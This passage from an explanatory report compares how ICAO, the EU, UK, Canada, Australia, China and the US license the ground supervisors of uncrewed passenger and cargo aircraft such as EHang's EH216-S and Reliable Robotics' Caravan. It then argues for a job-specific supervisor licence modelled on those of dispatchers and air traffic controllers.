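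These standards cover only international instrument flights, and each country keeps full authority over uncrewed aircraft in its own airspace. The United States could therefore set stricter or looser requirements for the supervisor of a Caravan flying between two American airports. ICAO's online training advice suggests that national regulators might ask for a practical test and possibly "an experience in manned aviation" for higher-risk drone flights. ICAO's *Training and Education General Recommendations* lets each country decide whether to give credit for existing qualifications.

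### How national rules compare

European Union rules divide uncrewed flights into open, specific and certified categories according to risk. Flights that carry people fall in the certified category, which requires an approved aircraft, an approved operator and, where applicable, a licensed remote pilot. The United Kingdom kept this framework after leaving the EU.

The EU has so far done more to define the licence for a pilot inside an air taxi than for a supervisor on the ground. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed the next stage of its rules in *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2023), covering crewed air taxis and the airworthiness of uncrewed aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that the crew licensing provisions were for piloted air taxis, and EUbusiness lists air taxi pilot licences among the resulting measures.

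In Europe, an aircraft's regulatory category depends less on its weight than on what it carries and where it flies. In June 2026 EASA proposed standard conditions that would keep farm drones of up to 750 kg out of the certified category, according to DroneXL (2026). EHang's two-seat air taxi weighs about 620 kg at takeoff, but it would be in the certified category because it carries people.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority has also developed a policy on remote pilot competency, according to a CAA decision on its guidance. Canada handles uncrewed aircraft over 150 kg through special flight operations certificates, so the authorities can set the pilot's qualifications for each operation. Australia has a remote pilot licence, and holders of a crewed-aircraft or air traffic control licence can get credit for the theory.

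| Rules | Aircraft covered | Licence required | Credit for a crewed-aircraft licence | One person with several aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, outside Parts 107 and 108 | Larger aircraft such as the Caravan | Commercial certificate and instrument rating for commercial instrument flights | It is the requirement | Case by case |
| ICAO | Uncrewed aircraft on international instrument flights | Remote pilot licence | Each country decides | Not in the required knowledge |
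| EU and UK | Certified category, including all passenger flights | Remote pilot licence where applicable, with details unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Canada | Over 150 kg | Set for each operation | Case by case | Case by case |
| Australia | Larger drones and most commercial flights | Remote pilot licence | Credit for theory | Needs approval |
| China | Over 150 kg | Licence for large uncrewed aircraft | None listed | Special provision for "distributed operation" |

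None of these rules outside the United States generally requires a crewed-aircraft licence. That is some evidence that regulators think people can learn the job without flying, but few of these countries have any routine flights by large uncrewed civil aircraft whose safety record they could use to check this.

### China's licence and EHang's operators

China has gone further than the others in writing rules and approving passenger flights. The Ministry of Transport's rules for the safe operation of civil uncrewed aircraft, *民用无人驾驶航空器运行安全管理规则* (2024), require a state licence for operating small, medium and large uncrewed aircraft, with a few exceptions. Applicants must complete theoretical and practical training and pass an exam in each. Holders of a licence for large aircraft must pass a proficiency check every 12 months. Anyone who operates in airspace shared with crewed aircraft must also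 meet language and radio requirements.

The rules don't list a crewed-aircraft licence as a requirement. They let applicants count certain training from non-civil organisations and foreign drone instructors, but don't mention credit for flying crewed aircraft. A medical certificate is required only for international instrument flights and when the regulator decides the operation calls for one.

Two other provisions would suit remote supervisors. If an aircraft's design prevents an applicant from performing a required manoeuvre, the regulator can issue a restricted licence instead of refusing one. Someone could then qualify on an aircraft without manual controls but remain barred from aircraft that need them. The regulator also suspends or revokes the licence of an operator who causes an accident, whereas Part 108 would have no such sanction against individuals.

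China doesn't require a state licence for every job, however. Manufacturers train and test the operators of farm drones of up to 150 kg that fly over fields. Under a separate provision for "distributed operation", in which several stations or terminals share the work of operating an aircraft, the company must obtain the appropriate operator licence. This provision could suit a fleet centre that hands faulty aircraft to a second person, as NASA's Langley centre intends to do.

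In March 2025 China's aviation regulator issued its first operator certificates for uncrewed aircraft that carry people. The two recipients, a Guangzhou subsidiary of the manufacturer EHang and a joint venture in Hefei, both use the EH216-S. EHang says the certificates at first allowed sightseeing flights that return to their starting point, but not trips between two places. The aircraft flies a preset route while a ground control system directs it, and nobody on board acts as pilot.

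To qualify, the companies needed operating staff who met the requirements of China's drone regulation, according to People's Daily's *“空中的士”飞入现实* (2025). The EH216-S is heavy enough to count as a large uncrewed aircraft, so its operators would ordinarily need the licence for large aircraft. Neither People's Daily nor EHang says which licences the staff held, or whether any of them had flown crewed aircraft.

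The regulator's special conditions for the EH216-S, which China submitted to ICAO, also cover the remote crew interface, the data links and the ground control station. EHang helps its customers train drone operators and has partnered with China's main civil aviation flight university, 50SkyShades reports.

EHang's approval is the clearest example of a regulator allowing commercial passenger flights without generally requiring ground staff to hold a crewed-aircraft licence. It is a less useful guide to the Caravan or to air taxis in busy airspace, because the EH216-S can fly for only about 25 minutes and at first flew short local loops, so its operators had far fewer decisions to make about weather, fuel and diversions. When People's Daily visited Hefei, the demonstration aircraft was flying empty and the passenger service had not opened.

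### What Wisk and Reliable Robotics have said

Wisk has not committed to a particular licence for its supervisors. In November 2023, in *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, it asked whether they would be commercial pilots, air traffic controllers or both. The company said it would suggest requirements to the FAA, which would make the final decision.

By then Wisk had spent several months testing its supervisor station with both pilots and non-pilots. One round of tests examined how a supervisor of several aircraft handled multiple instructions from air traffic control. This testing was close to the comparison that the Wing and later Wisk simulations lacked, but Wisk said it could not share its findings. It reported only that some changes to the station and procedures improved performance significantly and others moderately, and did not say how pilots compared with non-pilots.

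Wisk has described the supervisor's job differently to different audiences. Gary Gysin, as chief executive, told the consultancy Roland Berger that the role is "more akin to ATC than a traditional pilot". In *Written Testimony of Tyler Painter* (2025), the company's chief financial officer told Congress that "remote crewmembers" would supervise the aircraft and talk to controllers, but he didn't name a licence.

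Wisk also wants the job to be open to people who can't meet the medical standards for airline pilots, and gives the example of someone who uses a wheelchair. That is a good argument for changing the medical requirements, but it doesn't establish what supervisors need to know or whether they should have flying experience.

Supervisors may also end up doing less of the radio work that now gives pilots an advantage. Lovegren, a Wisk executive, told Aviation Week that the company hopes to work with the FAA to reduce or eliminate tasks such as calling in each takeoff by voice. He expects that technology, procedures and regulation will initially limit how many aircraft each person supervises. If digital messages replace most voice calls, a licence designed around today's radio work could soon be out of date.

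Reliable Robotics has more consistently called its ground operator a pilot. Its co-founder Robert Rose told Fortune in 2020 that a human pilot at a ground station would monitor the company's cargo aircraft and talk to air traffic control. AviationPros reports that the company later flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised it from 50 miles away.

Neither account specifies the pilot's licence. But Rose also told Fortune that autonomous aircraft could fly much longer distances "within the existing regulations". If he was including pilot licensing, Reliable's remote pilots would need the commercial certificate, instrument rating and 1,200 hours that apply to a conventional cargo flight. The company could then start operations without waiting for a new licence, but would have to hire from the same limited pool of pilots as regional airlines.

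### The pilot unions' case

The Air Line Pilots Association has long argued that remote pilots should meet standards equivalent to those for pilots of crewed aircraft in the same kind of operation. It and other unions also want at least two pilots in every airliner cockpit, partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. An arrangement with one supervisor for three aircraft would have far fewer people per aircraft.

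Standards can be "equivalent" without requiring the same licence. ICAO's remote pilot licence covers much of the same knowledge as an instrument rating and includes a practical test, but it requires no flying on board an aircraft. The unions' strongest argument for requiring such experience is that only flying can teach judgement under real danger, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

In response to concerns about jobs, Wisk says that it doesn't propose to replace pilots on commercial airliners and that supervisors will fill new positions. On safety, it says the aircraft will handle frequent and time-critical tasks, leaving people free for complex tasks that arise less often. This division of work is reasonable, but Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors will need regular simulator practice, whatever their background.

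Unions and companies also have money at stake, because union members' licences are worth more when more jobs require them, while companies save on wages and recruitment when fewer do. That is another reason for Wisk to publish its comparison of pilots and non-pilots.

### A licence for the supervising job

States license aircraft dispatchers and air traffic controllers for safety-critical work without requiring them to learn to fly. A state could likewise license remote supervisors for the tasks they perform at the station.

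According to the FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), the agency certifies airline dispatchers who meet its requirements for eligibility, knowledge, training and skill. Dispatchers must be at least 23 years old, and an approved training course lasts at least 200 hours.

The FAA doesn't require this certificate for charter flights by large airlines. For those flights, "flight followers" need only authorisation from the company's director of operations, although the FAA says their centres are largely identical to dispatch centres. The agency already uses both individual licensing and employer approval for much the same job. Air taxis seem closer to scheduled flights, because members of the public will buy tickets without knowing how well a company trains its staff.

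Dispatchers' working conditions also affect safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FAA let a few airlines' dispatchers work from home. Congress banned this in 2024, except when a dispatch centre is out of action, although the FAA knew of no accidents linked to it. The FAA's concerns about working outside these centres include secure internet access, suitable communication equipment and distractions. These concerns apply at least as strongly to a supervisor who sends commands to aircraft, so a regulator should approve the control room as well as license the supervisor.

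A supervisor's licence could be specific to the job, as an air traffic controller's is in China. The Ministry of Transport's controller licensing rules, *民用航空空中交通管制员执照管理规则* (2026), divide the work into eight categories, including airport control, area control and operations monitoring. Each licence records the holder's categories and place of work, and the holder may do only work that matches these entries. A supervisor's licence could similarly name the control station, the type of aircraft and the maximum number of aircraft the holder may supervise.

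Suppose a supervisor qualifies to oversee three air taxis from Wisk's station. To move to a cargo company, the supervisor would need training and a test on the new station, but not another exam on weather or airspace. Wisk would also have to retest its supervisors before raising the number of aircraft from three to ten, which would address Politowicz and colleagues' concern about larger fleets.

Supervisors are most like dispatchers and controllers in routine work, where they all have to notice when one of several flights departs from its plan. Training can focus on that skill, and realistic simulators can test it.

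The comparison with dispatchers and controllers is weakest when something goes wrong with the aircraft. If a dispatcher suggests a route through ice, or a controller assigns an altitude that the aircraft can't reach, a pilot on board can refuse. The pilot also sees and feels what the aircraft is doing and can try something that nobody on the ground has thought of. A remote supervisor has no pilot on board to do this. The automation may reject a command that the aircraft can't carry out, but it may still follow an unwise one.

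A supervisor's licence would therefore have to test more than the dispatcher's or controller's exam does. It would also have to cover aircraft systems, performance and emergencies, as ICAO's remote pilot licence does, and include a practical test of managing several flights at once.

The first examiners would find it hard to set a pass mark because there is little experience to base it on. Many would probably come from piloting and might mark applicants down for doing things differently from a pilot. To guard against that, a regulator could run a trial test with former controllers, dispatchers and pilots, using examiners who don't know their backgrounds. It could then compare the scores with how well they perform on the job.
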